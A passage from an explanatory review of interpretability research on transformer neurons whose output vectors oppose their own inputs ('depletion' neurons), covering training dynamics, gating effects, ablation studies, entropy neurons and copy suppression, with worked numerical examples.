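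The lengths of the vectors also affect m. If ū has length 4 and w_out has length 2, an angle of 100 degrees gives m ≈ −1.4. If both have length 1, m can't fall below −1 even at 180 degrees. Oh and colleagues call the sixteen neurons with the largest |m| in each layer the layer's core. These neurons therefore have the strongest feedback, but not necessarily the most extreme cosines.

In the three 405-million-parameter models, 83.2% of the neurons were opposed, as were 1,135 of the 1,152 core neurons (98.5%). Before training, about half were opposed, as we would expect by chance. The 83.2% figure may be too low, because it comes from only eight text positions and many neurons have an m close to zero. On 4,096 positions, about 95% of the neurons in these models were opposed. Most of the few amplifying core neurons were in the last layers.

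A language model examined the core neurons of smaller models that Oh and colleagues had trained on different kinds of text. In models trained on children's stories, it found neurons that respond to eating vocabulary and have output vectors that lower the scores of "eat", "ate", "hungry" and "food". In models trained on books, it found neurons that respond to female names and titles and lower the scores of "her" and "she". These neurons resemble the simple picture of a depletion neuron, but most opposed neurons seemed to respond to one subject and affect words about another.

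An opposed neuron can still help the model predict the next token, even though it writes against the direction that activates it. Oh and colleagues removed each core neuron in turn and measured the effect on the score of the actual next token, relative to the average score. In OLMo-1B, 85 of the 243 opposed core neurons clearly raised that token's score and 15 clearly lowered it. In one of the 405-million-parameter models, 40 of 381 clearly raised it and 68 clearly lowered it. "Clearly" here means that a 95% interval excluded zero, so we should expect a few cases in each group by chance.

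### Testing whether training matches the vectors

Nearly every neuron in a layer could be opposed without any learned match between individual input and output vectors. If all the layer's input vectors leaned one way and all its output vectors leaned the other, any pairing would look opposed. Oh and colleagues tested for a learned match by shuffling a layer's output vectors among its neurons.

They compared the arrangements using the layer's Jacobian, the matrix J that describes how a small change in the stream changes the layer's output. It is the sum of w_out uᵀ over all the neurons, where u is a neuron's effective reader at that position. Their score measures how symmetric J is:

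C(J) = ⟨J, Jᵀ⟩ / ‖J‖²

The numerator is the sum of the products of each entry of J and the matching entry of its transpose, and the denominator is the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix and −1 for an antisymmetric one. For a single neuron, the score equals cos²θ, so strong opposition and strong amplification both raise it, and only the sign of m distinguishes them.

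Every trained model scored higher than all 999 of its random re-pairings, while untrained models scored within the random range. Combining the input vectors of one trained model with the output vectors of another also gave scores close to random. Differences in scale do not explain the result, because 99% of the gap remained when Oh and colleagues shuffled output vectors only among neurons with similar activity and output length. This is strong evidence that training matches each output vector to its own neuron's input.

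The match and the opposition have partly different causes. When Oh and colleagues trained small models on web text with all its tokens in random order, the trained pairing still beat every re-pairing, but the strongly opposed cores didn't form. They then shuffled the text in short chunks, keeping the token order within each chunk. The core's total pairing coordinate reached a tenth of its normal value with chunks of two tokens, more than half with four, and the full value with 32. The opposition therefore depends on relationships between nearby tokens, and word frequencies alone don't produce it. Models trained on web pages, stories, news and books all developed it.

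### When the opposition appears

The opposition appears very early in training. In the 405-million-parameter models, 56% of neurons were opposed at step 100 of 15,470, and 97% were by step 1,000. In published models with saved training checkpoints, the strongest neurons became opposed long before their opposition became strong. The figures below are medians over each model's layers, excluding the first and last.

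| Model | Core becomes mostly opposed for good (step) | Sum of all neurons' \|m\| reaches half its final value (step) | Core's \|m\| when it becomes opposed, as a share of its final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, five seeds | 200 | 20,000 | 1% |
| Pythia-160M | 128 | 11,000 | 9% |
| Pythia-410M | 1,000 | 14,000 | 3% |
| Pythia-1B | 1,000 | 20,000 | 2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 23,000 | 2% |

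The order in which layers become opposed hardly varies between random seeds, but it depends on how the model is trained. In the five GPT-2 models, the deepest layers became opposed first and the first layer last, after a long period of amplifying. In the 405-million-parameter models, the first layer became opposed first. Oh and colleagues tried two features of the GPT-2 training recipe on a smaller model, but neither reversed the order.

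Most of the strongest early neurons remain opposed to their own input, but the tokens they promote at the end of training have nothing in common with those they promoted when they first became opposed. A word label like "again" therefore describes a neuron at one point in training, while its opposition to its own input usually began much earlier.

We can see part of the cause in the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. At step 100, the gradient was pushing 55–56% of the output vectors against their effective readers, a small but systematic majority. By step 1,000, it was pushing about as many toward their readers as against them, and this was still true at the end of training. Oh and colleagues observed the push that creates the opposition, but they don't explain why the loss favors it.

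### Moving and reversing output vectors

Another experiment tested which of a neuron's vectors adapts to the other. Oh and colleagues paused the training of their smallest models, shuffled the output vectors among the neurons of each layer, and resumed training. Each output vector turned toward the one its new neuron would have had without the shuffle, while the input vectors barely moved. When they shuffled the input vectors instead, the output vectors again adapted more than the input vectors did.

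This follows from how gradients work. For a plain neuron, the gradient for w_out is

∂L/∂w_out = Σ f(w_in · x) × ∂L/∂x′

where L is the loss, the sum runs over positions, and x′ is the stream after the neuron has written to it. Positions where the neuron is nearly inactive contribute almost nothing. So w_out adapts to whatever helps in the contexts that w_in selects, and if it moves to a different neuron, it adapts to that neuron's contexts.

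The output vectors recovered only partly. After the three earlier interruptions, they ended with a cosine of 0.2 to 0.6 with the vectors that normal training would have put in their place. The loss still came within 0.004 nats of normal, and most of its recovery happened before the vectors had turned halfway to their final positions. Training tends to rebuild the original pairing, but a model can predict about as well with a different one.

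Oh and colleagues also reversed the sixteen most opposed output vectors in every layer of the finished 405-million-parameter models. Compared with reversing other vectors of similar size and activity, this raised the loss by 0.20 nats per token and shifted the predictions toward common tokens. Reversing the most amplifying vectors had no clear effect on token frequency. The shift toward common tokens is surprising because core neurons' output vectors resemble slightly more common tokens than comparison neurons' vectors do, so reversing them should directly favor rarer tokens. Later layers probably explain the discrepancy, since they undo more than 90% of the core's direct effect on the next-token score.

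Removing only the part of each output vector that is parallel to the neuron's effective reader tests how much a model depends on the opposition itself. In a single layer, this raised the loss by 0.004 to 0.59 nats, compared with at most 0.01 for removing a random part of the same size. Most of the increase came from one direction that the neurons in a layer share. Removing only the shared part raised the loss by about 6 nats when added up over the layers, while removing only the rest raised it by less than 0.4. The models therefore depend heavily on weakening one shared direction per layer, and much less on each neuron's opposition to its own input.

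### Why the two counts differ

Both studies examined OLMo-1B, so we can compare their measures on one model. In layer 9, 17% of the neurons are conditional depletion neurons, with an input-output cosine below −0.5. If we count every neuron with a negative cosine, the share in the middle layers is between 60% and 80%. If we instead classify neurons by their response to real text, the share is about 90% or more. Loosening the cutoff therefore explains most of the difference in these layers.

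Near the input, the cutoff explains almost none of the gap between the neurons' weights and their measured behavior. In OLMo-1B's first layer, only one neuron in 200 has a negative dot product between w_in and w_out, so by their weights nearly all of them should strengthen what they read. When measured on text, all but one in 200 oppose it.

Closed gates cause this reversal. If a neuron's gate is closed on most tokens, the average of Swish(g) can be negative. When it is, ū points roughly opposite to w_in, so an output vector along w_in points roughly opposite to ū.

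The evidence for this explanation is good. In the first quarter of OLMo-1B's layers, the share of neurons whose gates were closed on average rose from 18% to 84% over training. Meanwhile, the agreement between the signs from the weights and the signs measured on text fell from 80% to 17%, with the decline starting in the first layer. When Oh and colleagues left out the contributions from positions with closed gates, agreement rose to 90–92% in every gated model they tested. Leaving out randomly chosen contributions of the same size didn't have this effect. In a control model that used ReLU in its gates, and so had no negative region, agreement averaged 97%.

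However, an average can hide what happens when the gate opens. Take an enrichment neuron whose gate value is −1 on 95% of tokens and 3 on the other 5%. The average of Swish(g) is about −0.11, so the neuron counts as opposed. It slightly weakens what it reads on most tokens, but on the other 5% it strengthens what it reads with a gate factor of 2.86, more than ten times the size of its usual −0.27. The weights correctly describe the rare strong responses, while the measurement on text describes the usual weak ones. The weak responses can matter too. Oh and colleagues cite evidence from Kong and colleagues that negative gate values affect what a model does.

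The contrast between old and new models may therefore be smaller than it looks. Early neurons in plain models often have negative cosines and push back directly, but early neurons in OLMo-1B, which have positive cosines and mostly closed gates, push back too. Whether this also applies to the early-middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, where conditional enrichment is most common, depends on how often the gates there are open, which can't be determined from the weights. The weights are a better guide to late neurons, such as the one for "again". In the last two layers of OLMo-1B, they give about the same share of opposed neurons as measurements on text.

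## What depletion does for the model's predictions

Researchers have suggested that depletion neurons could help a model predict the next word by clearing out information it no longer needs, separating words that fit similar contexts, or keeping the model from becoming overconfident. The evidence for each is indirect, because studies have measured these neurons' weights and activations far more often than they have removed the neurons to see what changes.

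### Removing the neurons or their opposition

*Weakening Neurons* addresses the question most directly. Its subtitle calls weakening "an input-output functionality in transformers with outsize influence". According to Oh and colleagues, it classifies the neurons of gated models by the cosine between w_in and w_out and compares them with mismatched pairs, which combine one neuron's input vector with another's output vector. Like the earlier test with shuffled output vectors, this comparison distinguishes a relationship between a neuron's own input and output vectors from a tendency shared across a layer. Oh and colleagues summarize the classification but don't report the size of the influence.

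The influence of depletion neurons on predictions is hard to measure fairly. Their gates tend to be open more often than those of other neurons, so removing them should change more predictions even if the direction of their output doesn't matter. A good control group would therefore come from the same layers and have similar activity and output vectors of similar length.

The test's result also depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Suppose the activation is −1 before some words and −3 before others, with an average of −2. Setting it to zero removes both the variation and the constant subtraction, while setting it to −2 removes only the variation. The "again" neuron subtracts its output vector on at least two thirds of tokens, so these two tests could give very different results. Only setting the activation to its average would show whether the neuron's response to context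 improves the model's predictions.

Prediction loss rose when Oh and colleagues removed the part of each output vector that lies along the neuron's effective reader. This doesn't show that the opposition is better than some alternative, because later layers learn to work with the streams they receive, and removing any regular contribution can disrupt them.

The timing also suggests that the opposition isn't useful from the start. The loss began to depend on this part of the output vectors only between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of training. By then, nearly all neurons in the 405-million-parameter models were already opposed. The opposition may begin as a side effect of early training that the rest of the model later depends on. Oh and colleagues leave its purpose open.

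### Clearing out information before the output

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* proposes that transformers process text in four overlapping stages. In detokenization, the model combines word pieces and nearby words into larger units. In feature engineering, it builds information about the subject of the text. In prediction ensembling, it turns that information into candidates for the next token. In residual sharpening, it suppresses features that don't help with the final choice. Gerstner and Schütze hypothesize that enrichment neurons do much of the feature engineering and depletion neurons much of the residual sharpening.

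The current word is a simple example of what a model may need to remove. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix to look up a token's initial vector and to compute the final scores. In these models, the stream at the word "review" begins with the direction that predicts another "review". If enough of it remained at the end, the model would tend to repeat itself. A depletion neuron that reads this direction and subtracts it would prevent that. Gerstner and Schütze describe the token-detecting neurons in OPT's early layers as suppressing repetitions, but those may not be depletion neurons.

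Removing a feature can sharpen the prediction even if the feature doesn't directly affect any word's score. The final normalization divides the stream by its size, so shortening the stream increases the weight of every remaining component. If the feature accounts for a fifth of the stream's squared length, removing it reduces the length to √0.8, or about 89%, of its previous value, and all scores grow by about 12%. With three candidates scored 4, 2 and 0, the probability of the first rises from 86.7% to 89.4%.

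The main evidence that depletion neurons clear out information is that neurons classified as depletion neurons by their weights are relatively common in late layers. But evidence from how layers respond to text fits less well. Oh and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of a layer's Jacobian to measure whether the layer tends to reduce or enlarge small changes in the stream. Negative eigenvalues correspond to directions in which the layer counteracts changes. From the fifth to the twenty-first of the 24 layers in their largest models, negative eigenvalues contributed more than 90% of the sum of squared eigenvalues. In OLMo-1B's last layer, they contributed less than half, and the neurons with the strongest feedback mostly amplified what they read. Amplifying the leading candidate could also sharpen a prediction, but it wouldn't clear out information.

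Models also seem to remove information throughout their depth. Oh and colleagues measured how much of neurons' contributions remained in later layers, relative to what the residual stream would preserve if those layers left them alone. About three fifths remained after four layers and about a fifth after twelve. These figures fit a steady loss of about 12% per layer, since 0.88⁴ is about 0.60 and 0.88¹² is about 0.22. Contributions from different kinds of neurons lasted about equally long. The two averages show no sign of a separate clearing stage, though removal could still be faster at the very end.

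Residual sharpening is a plausible role for some late depletion neurons, but it can't explain why neurons in nearly every layer weaken whatever activates them. A better test would identify a feature that earlier layers use, such as the language of a text, and measure whether depletion neurons remove it once no later layer uses it. If they do, ablating them should leave the feature in the final residual stream and make the predictions worse.

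### Separating words that fit similar contexts

Gerstner and Schütze suggested that the "again" neuron prevents the model from predicting "again" where a similar word, such as "meanwhile", fits better. Suppose the two words' directions have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.3. If the neuron subtracts five units of the "again" direction, then, ignoring normalization, the score of "again" falls by 5 and that of "meanwhile" by 1.5. "Meanwhile" gains 3.5 relative to "again", which multiplies the ratio of its probability to that of "again" by about 33.

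However, this correction also lowers the odds of "meanwhile" against an unrelated word by a factor of about 4.5, because the unrelated word's score doesn't change. The subtraction helps if "again" is the main competitor and may hurt otherwise. A neuron could leave the score of "meanwhile" unchanged by subtracting only the part of the "again" direction that is perpendicular to the "meanwhile" direction. With an output vector of the same length, this would still lower the score of "again" about 95% as much.

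The neuron's weights could therefore provide some evidence of whether training shaped it to avoid suppressing "meanwhile", "instead" and "later". The direction of "again" overlaps with the directions of these words. If the neuron's output vector is nearly perpendicular to theirs despite this overlap, training may have shaped it that way. If the output vector shares the overlap, the neuron suppresses all of them to some extent. It could still separate "again" from the other words, but so could any other neuron that subtracts "again".

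This neuron would be unusually easy to test by ablation because it is in the last layer, where nothing can compensate for its absence. Researchers could subtract its contribution from the final stream, repeat the normalization and compare the probabilities with and without it. If the hypothesis is right, removing the neuron should lower the probability of "meanwhile" where "meanwhile" follows, mostly because "again" becomes more likely.

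### Reducing overconfidence

It can make sense for a model to oppose its own best guess because the training loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a word follows a certain kind of context 70% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of 95%. If we consider only whether the word appears or not, the average loss is

−0.7 × ln(0.95) − 0.3 × ln(0.05) ≈ 0.93 nats

If the model gave the word a probability of 70%, its average loss would be about 0.61 nats. It can reduce its loss to this level by lowering the word's score by about 2.1. The word remains the top prediction, so the model is right just as often, but its loss is lower when it is wrong.

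A depletion neuron with an open gate could reduce the model's overconfidence in a word, since it subtracts more of the word's direction when more of that direction is present. Gurnee and colleagues proposed a similar role for suppression neurons. But the "again" neuron slightly raises the score of "again" after "once", where the word is most plausible. If the neuron reduces overconfidence, it must do so mainly in other contexts.

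A model can also reduce its confidence without targeting any particular word. Entropy neurons, which researchers described in 2024 in several models of up to 7 billion parameters, have unusually long output vectors but little direct effect on the scores, because they write mostly along directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero. This makes the stream longer, so the final normalization divides it by a larger number and all the scores shrink together. For example, doubling the stream's length in this way affects three candidates as follows.

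| | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Original probability | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Score after the stream doubles in length | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| New probability | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

The order of the tokens stays the same, but the distribution has higher entropy, meaning the model is less certain. In the same work, the researchers described token frequency neurons, which change each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These neurons move the prediction toward or away from general word frequencies, which are a reasonable guess when the context provides little information.

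Gerstner and Schütze found two entropy neurons in OLMo-7B-0424, and both are conditional depletion neurons. Only about 3.5% of the model's neurons belong to this class, so two neurons drawn at random would both belong to it about once in 800 tries. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because entropy neurons act on the final normalization and so tend to be in late layers, where the mix of classes is different. Two neurons are also too few to establish a general connection between entropy neurons and conditional depletion.

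It is also unclear whether depletion helps an entropy neuron reduce confidence. Suppose the part of the residual stream that affects the scores has length 100, and a perpendicular part, which the output matrix ignores, has length 30. A depletion neuron reads the perpendicular part and adds a vector in the opposite direction. The table shows the effect as the length of that vector increases.

| Amount added in the opposite direction | Perpendicular part afterward | Total length | Size of all scores |
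|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 104.4 | 100% |
| 30 | 0 | 100.0 | 104.4% |
| 60 | −30 | 104.4 | 100% |
| 90 | −60 | 116.6 | 89.5% |

At first the neuron shortens the stream, which makes the model more confident. It reduces confidence only once it has added more than twice what was there, or if a slightly closed gate makes it enlarge the perpendicular part instead. Real output vectors point only partly against the input vector, so the neuron can also lengthen the stream by adding a component perpendicular to it. We can't tell from the weights alone which effect is larger. We would need to measure the stream's length on real text with and without the two OLMo neurons.

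Entropy neurons also affect how much models copy from their context. A case study in the 2024 work found that they help control a model's confidence during induction, when a sequence repeats and the model predicts whatever followed it the first time. In 2025, other researchers studied prompts that contradict what a model learned in training, such as by naming the wrong capital for a country. They found that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context in a range of models, and that ablating these neurons significantly changes the generated text.

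A pure change of scale can't produce all of this. If every score shrinks by the same factor, the top token stays on top, so a model that always chooses the top token would generate the same text. Scaling can change the text if the model samples from its probabilities, and one different token can then alter everything after it. If the model doesn't sample, the text changes only if the neurons also change the ranking, either directly or through later layers. Entropy neurons have a moderate effect on the ranking, so both explanations are possible. The neurons in the work on copying were selected for their effect on entropy, so that work doesn't show that opposition between input and output vectors plays any part.

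When Oh and colleagues reversed the most opposed output vectors, the model's predictions shifted toward common tokens. These neurons therefore seem to normally keep the model from falling back on word frequencies. Reducing confidence would shift predictions toward those frequencies, so the result is slight evidence against a general role in reducing confidence.

### Attention heads that oppose copying

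Attention heads can suppress predictions too. In GPT-2 small, an attention head in the second-to-last layer lowers the score of a word that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared in the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and subtracts that word's direction, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues named this copy suppression in 2023. They attributed about 77% of the head's effect to it and found that it improved the model's calibration.

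Copy suppression resembles conditional depletion because an attention head responds to a predicted word and writes its opposite, but only if the word appeared earlier. An MLP neuron can't detect this on its own because its input comes only from the current position, but it could use information that an earlier attention head has brought there. McDougall and colleagues explained copy suppression through the weights of one attention head, and their result doesn't depend on depletion neurons.

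Such opposition can be fragile. Some attention heads in GPT-2 lower the score of the correct name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examined how removing some of a model's weights affects heads of this kind. In all twelve conditions, the heads' suppressive role became disconnected or reversed rather than merely weakening. The paper suggests that these heads must target a specific token precisely, but it doesn't test this. Depletion neurons might be similarly sensitive, since their suppression would introduce an error if whatever it normally corrects were missing.

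### Late layers and apparent self-repair

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. When they ablated one attention layer, another often compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the model's top token.

The second finding can produce something that looks like repair. Suppose earlier layers give the correct word a score of 10 and a late MLP subtracts 40% of it, leaving 6. If an ablation lowers the score from earlier layers to 5, the MLP subtracts only 2, leaving 3. The final score falls by 3 instead of 5, even though no component added new support for the word. Late depletion neurons would respond this way. But McGrath and colleagues measured the total output of each MLP layer, so other neurons that suppress likely words could be responsible.

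*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured real backups in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The correct name normally scored 2.583 higher than the other name. Removing the main attention heads for the task reduced this margin by only about 9%, to 2.357. The output of known backup heads grew by 15%, compared with less than 1% for random heads. Removing a backup head now reduced the margin by 0.104 instead of 0.047. These changes grew gradually as the researchers removed more of the main heads' output.

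Some neurons switch from opposing a prediction to supporting it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) studied neurons that influence verdicts such as "true" or "false" in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. When the researchers ablated the most important neurons more strongly, some neurons that had opposed the verdict, or barely affected it, began to support it. On the paper's scale, one MLP neuron scored about −2.9 in the intact model, then −0.5, +2.9, +4.0 and +4.1 at the first four ablation strengths.

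Depletion could explain the change of sign. Suppose a neuron with an open gate contributes −c × i, where i is the amount of some direction in the stream. An ablation of strength k removes k × r of that direction, so the contribution becomes

−c × (i − k × r)

The neuron's predicted contribution rises as k increases, and becomes positive once the ablation has removed more than was originally there. The neuron doesn't have to detect the damage or change its function for this to happen. But the formula predicts a steady rise, and the measured contribution leveled off after the second step. A change in the gate value or changes elsewhere in the model could have caused this. The neurons in this study may also have input and output vectors that don't oppose each other.

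These results make it harder to interpret an ablation of depletion neurons in any layer except the last. If predictions hardly change, later components may have compensated. If they change a lot, some of the damage may come from later components that still correct for the output the ablation removed. Measuring a neuron's direct effect and its final effect separately would help distinguish these cases.

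### Layers that undo part of the previous layer's output

Corrections also happen in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between what different layers add to the residual stream, combining each layer's attention and MLP outputs. The measurements were averaged over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, including several languages and some code. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. The outputs of layers further apart were usually perpendicular or slightly aligned. GPT-2 and Phi models didn't show this pattern.

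A simple model shows how much correction these values imply. Suppose every layer adds new content of length 1, in directions that no other layer uses, and removes a fraction r of the squared length of the previous layer's new content. Each layer's total output then has a squared length of 1 + r, and the cosine between adjacent layers is

−r / (1 + r)

An average cosine of −0.2 means that r = 0.25, so each layer removes a quarter of what the previous one added, measured by squared length. A cosine of −0.4 would require removing two thirds. The outputs of layers further apart would be perpendicular in this model, as they roughly are in real models.

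Patrawala and colleagues' interpretation, which they call "propose-and-reject", is that one layer adds several possible features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, so the next layer responds to the first. They also found a set of directions in which the next layer removes changes almost completely, and a smaller set in which it reinforces them.

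Corrections were more frequent on tokens whose meaning depends on context. In text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 of the 31 adjacent layer pairs had a cosine below −0.1 at a line break, compared with 7.6 at "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation also had high counts. In long Wikipedia articles, the count rose by about one for every additional 1,000 tokens of context. This fits the idea that layers use context to counteract earlier updates, though it doesn't show that any given correction improves the prediction.

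It is puzzling that the correction comes so soon. If a layer added temporary information that several later layers needed, we would expect the model to remove it only after they had all used it. When the very next layer removes it, only that layer can use it. Patrawala and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that freeing space in the stream is the whole explanation.

Depletion neurons could carry out some of these corrections. If one layer adds a direction and a depletion neuron in the next layer reads it, the neuron subtracts an amount that grows with what the first layer added. But the neuron reads the whole residual stream, so its response doesn't depend on which layer a component came from. To produce the observed pattern, it would have to read directions that mainly the previous layer uses, or remove them so completely that later layers have nothing left to correct.

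Other evidence suggests that the two phenomena are at least partly separate. The corrections between layers are strongest in the first two thirds of a model, whereas neurons with negative input-output cosines are more common near the end in gated models. GPT-2 lacks the corrections, but its strongest neurons oppose their own input. Opposition within neurons also appears earlier, in the first few percent of training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition between adjacent layers 5% of the way through training, and only began to show it at about 21%.

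Attention layers also contribute to the corrections, so MLP neurons can't account for all of them. Patrawala and colleagues studied whole layers and their attention and MLP parts, but didn't test whether depletion neurons are involved. Researchers could test this by ablating these neurons in one layer and checking whether the layer's output still opposes the previous layer's. Ablating an equal number of other neurons with similar activity would show whether any change is specific to depletion neurons.

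## Whether the contradiction lies in the model or in the description

The statement that the "again" neuron suppresses a word it also supports can be true if it means that the neuron adds the opposite of something already in the residual stream, but it is false if it means that the neuron contradicts itself. Researchers can measure whether the neuron adds this opposite.

### Logical and computational conflict

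At each position, this neuron multiplies w_out by a single number, so it either adds the vector or subtracts it. The same stream always gives the same number, so the neuron never responds to one stream in incompatible ways, as a contradiction would require. Its two readings can conflict over "again" because they measure the stream along vectors 44 degrees apart.

The computational claim concerns some direction d. The stream contains d · x of it, and the neuron adds A × (d · w_out), where A is the activation. If these two amounts have opposite signs, the neuron writes against d. By definition, every depletion neuron does this for the direction of w_in whenever its gate is open. If d is instead the token direction of "again", the claim needs evidence, because w_in only roughly resembles the opposite of that direction. Establishing a conflict with the model's prediction also requires showing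 that "again" was a serious candidate.

Even for this neuron, one of these claims can be true while the other is false. In the worked case, the invented stream with an open gate and a negative input value has 1.55 of "again" along w_out. Part of w_out lies outside the plane of the two reading vectors. If we add −4 along that part, g, i and the activation stay the same, but the amount along w_out falls to −0.43. The neuron then subtracts "again" from a stream that already points away from it. If streams were evenly spread, inferring the sign of the amount along w_out from the sign of i would give the wrong answer in about 17% of cases.

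### Whether the reading vectors stand for the word

The word labels come from multiplying weight vectors by the output matrix, which the model applies only to the final residual stream. An output vector in the last layer goes almost directly into that matrix, but a reading vector never does. Gerstner and Schütze list top tokens for this neuron's output vector but describe its reading vectors, w_in and w_gate, only as resembling the output vector or its opposite.

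Similarity doesn't carry over reliably from one vector to another. Suppose w_out has a cosine of 0.5 with the token direction of "again". Given the published cosines, w_in could have any cosine between −0.88 and 0.02 with that direction, and w_gate any cosine between −0.96 and 0.24. So the input vector could be almost unrelated to the word, and the gate vector could even point slightly toward it.

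These extremes would require an unusual alignment. If the rest of w_in were unrelated to the token direction, the cosine between w_in and that direction would be about −0.854 × 0.5 = −0.43, which is 27 times the typical magnitude for random vectors. The contexts also support the label, because both readings are often negative just before "again". The label is probably right for this neuron, though projecting both reading vectors directly would be a better check.

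The objection is much stronger in earlier layers. Avrahamy and colleagues ran their main tests at layers where they considered the projection valid. For Llama they chose middle-to-late layers, where the residual stream lines up best with the output matrix. They could also use an early layer in Gemma, because it has the same matrix for input and output. In another test on Gemma, they labeled neurons by taking the top tokens from the projection in each round and hiding them before the next, but this did no better than chance.

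A neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B shows how much the choice of matrix can matter. It activates on "Ireland", and its gate vector projects to words about Ireland and other Celtic nations. With the output matrix, Gerstner and Schütze found "UK" and "London" among the tokens for the *opposite* of its output vector, which suggests that the neuron pushes away from the UK. With the matrix that supplies the tokens' initial vectors, "Ireland" was among the top tokens for all three weight vectors, which suggests that the neuron works on a single concept, Ireland.

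However, a bad label can't create the opposition itself, because the pairing coordinate that Oh and colleagues use doesn't involve the vocabulary. If the labels turned out to be wrong, we could no longer say that the neuron opposes "again", but we could still say that it writes against what it reads.

### Strong opposition with little effect

The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so a neuron can have a cosine near −1 and still change almost nothing. Take a neuron with an input vector of length 1, an input-output cosine of −0.85 and a gate value of 1, in a stream with a standard deviation of 4. The neuron removes about 16% of the input value if its output vector has length 1, but only 1.6% if that length is 0.1.

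The pairing coordinate, which includes the lengths, is concentrated in a minority of neurons. In the largest models that Oh and colleagues trained, half of a layer's total squared pairing coordinate came from between 133 and 471 of its 4,096 neurons, or roughly 3% to 11%. Most neurons in these models are opposed, but many of them contribute little. A fair comparison between depletion neurons and others should therefore weight each neuron by the size of its effect.

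A large change in a word's score can also have little effect on the prediction. If a word has probability p and a neuron lowers its score by Δ, every other word's log-probability rises by

−ln(1 − p × (1 − e^(−Δ)))

This is about 0.19 nats with p = 20% and Δ = 2, but only about 0.00001 nats with p = 0.001% and Δ = 5. At most positions where the neuron subtracts "again", the word is already very unlikely, so the neuron may really write against it with almost no effect on the prediction.

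### The effect of the stream's average

The neuron's readings may also reflect something unrelated to the current word. We can write any stream as x = μ + δ, where μ is the average over all positions and δ is the difference at this one. The input value is then i = w_in · μ + w_in · δ, and only the second term depends on the context. Since i is negative on about 85% of tokens, its sign probably comes mostly from μ. Gerstner and Schütze interpret the raw signs, so they define "present" and "absent" relative to zero instead of the average.

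This matters for the word "suppress". We can split the neuron's contribution into a constant part and a varying part:

A × w_out = Ā × w_out + (A − Ā) × w_out

Here Ā is the neuron's average activation. If we moved the first term from the neuron to the layer as a fixed offset, the model would make exactly the same predictions. But with an average of −0.5, an activation of −0.2 would then count as support for "again", whereas in the usual description the neuron subtracts the word's direction at that activation.

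To see what the neuron might do around its average, suppose all three weight vectors have length 1, the average gate value is 0.7, and the average input value is −1. These averages fit the rough estimates in the worked case if one unit is one standard deviation. We then add or remove some of the "again" direction, measured along w_out.

| Change in "again" from the average | g | i | Activation | Effect on the word's score |
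|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.14 | 0.71 | 1.36 | raises it |
| −1 | 1.42 | −0.15 | −0.17 | lowers it slightly |
| 0 | 0.70 | −1.00 | −0.47 | lowers it |
| +1 | −0.02 | −1.85 | 0.02 | almost none |
| +2 | −0.74 | −2.71 | 0.65 | raises it |

The top rows show that this neuron also raises the word's score when the stream contains much less "again" than average, which the earlier description left out. The neuron suppresses the word only over a middle range, and one smooth rule produces all of this behavior.

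The example also separates two meanings of "opposes". At the average, the input value is negative, and the neuron subtracts "again", so it writes against what it reads when we count from zero. But a small increase in "again" makes it subtract *less*. By the formula for the direction to which a neuron effectively responds, the response to such an increase is

0.468 × (−0.854) + 0.823 × (−1) × (−0.722) ≈ +0.19

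where 0.468 and 0.823 are the value and slope of Swish at 0.7. A positive result means that the neuron amplifies small changes, as an enrichment neuron with an open gate would. Oh and colleagues would count it as "amplifying" if this held on average over real inputs, although its input-output cosine is −0.85. The result stays positive for average gate values up to about 1.1.

So the average could account for much of the apparent suppression, but it can't explain the change of sign. GLUScope's records include the real averages for g and i, so it would be easy to check how much of the suppression they explain.

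### Cancellation and selection

Other neurons might cancel the "again" neuron's output. The last layer of OLMo-7B has 11,008 neurons, and their contributions add up. If the "again" neuron subtracts five units of a direction and the others add five, the layer's net contribution to that direction is zero. It would then be wrong to say that the layer suppresses the word, but still correct to say that the neuron does, because without it the layer would add five units.

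About seven in ten neurons in Oh and colleagues' largest models write against what activates them. In earlier layers, their output serves mainly as input to later neurons, so it may be wrong to describe this as a conflict over the next word.

The objection about selection is harder to answer. All six neurons in Gerstner and Schütze's main case studies are in the last four layers, and they acknowledge that readers could accuse them of cherry-picking. They chose neurons with high kurtosis, which Avrahamy and colleagues later found to be typical of neurons with one clear meaning. In OLMo-7B, the median neuron from an existing set of such "concept vectors" had a higher kurtosis than 95% of random neurons in the same layers. Choosing neurons with high kurtosis therefore almost guaranteed that they would have a clear word label. Selection can't explain why more than 13,000 neurons in this model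 have strongly opposed input and output vectors, but it means the case studies give us no reason to think that most of those neurons switch between suppressing and supporting a word.

Another of the six neurons shows that behavior without an obvious purpose may still be learned. Neuron 10972 in layer 30 promotes "when", and one of its strongest activations came after "puts you on multiple webpages at", where "when" makes no sense. The actual text continued with "as soon as". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that a program had paraphrased an original containing "at once", and that the model had also seen a version with "at when". They found one such version online. The "again" neuron's response to "door" could have a similarly obscure cause, so the lack of a visible pattern doesn't prove that the overlap is accidental.

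### Whether a single neuron is the right unit

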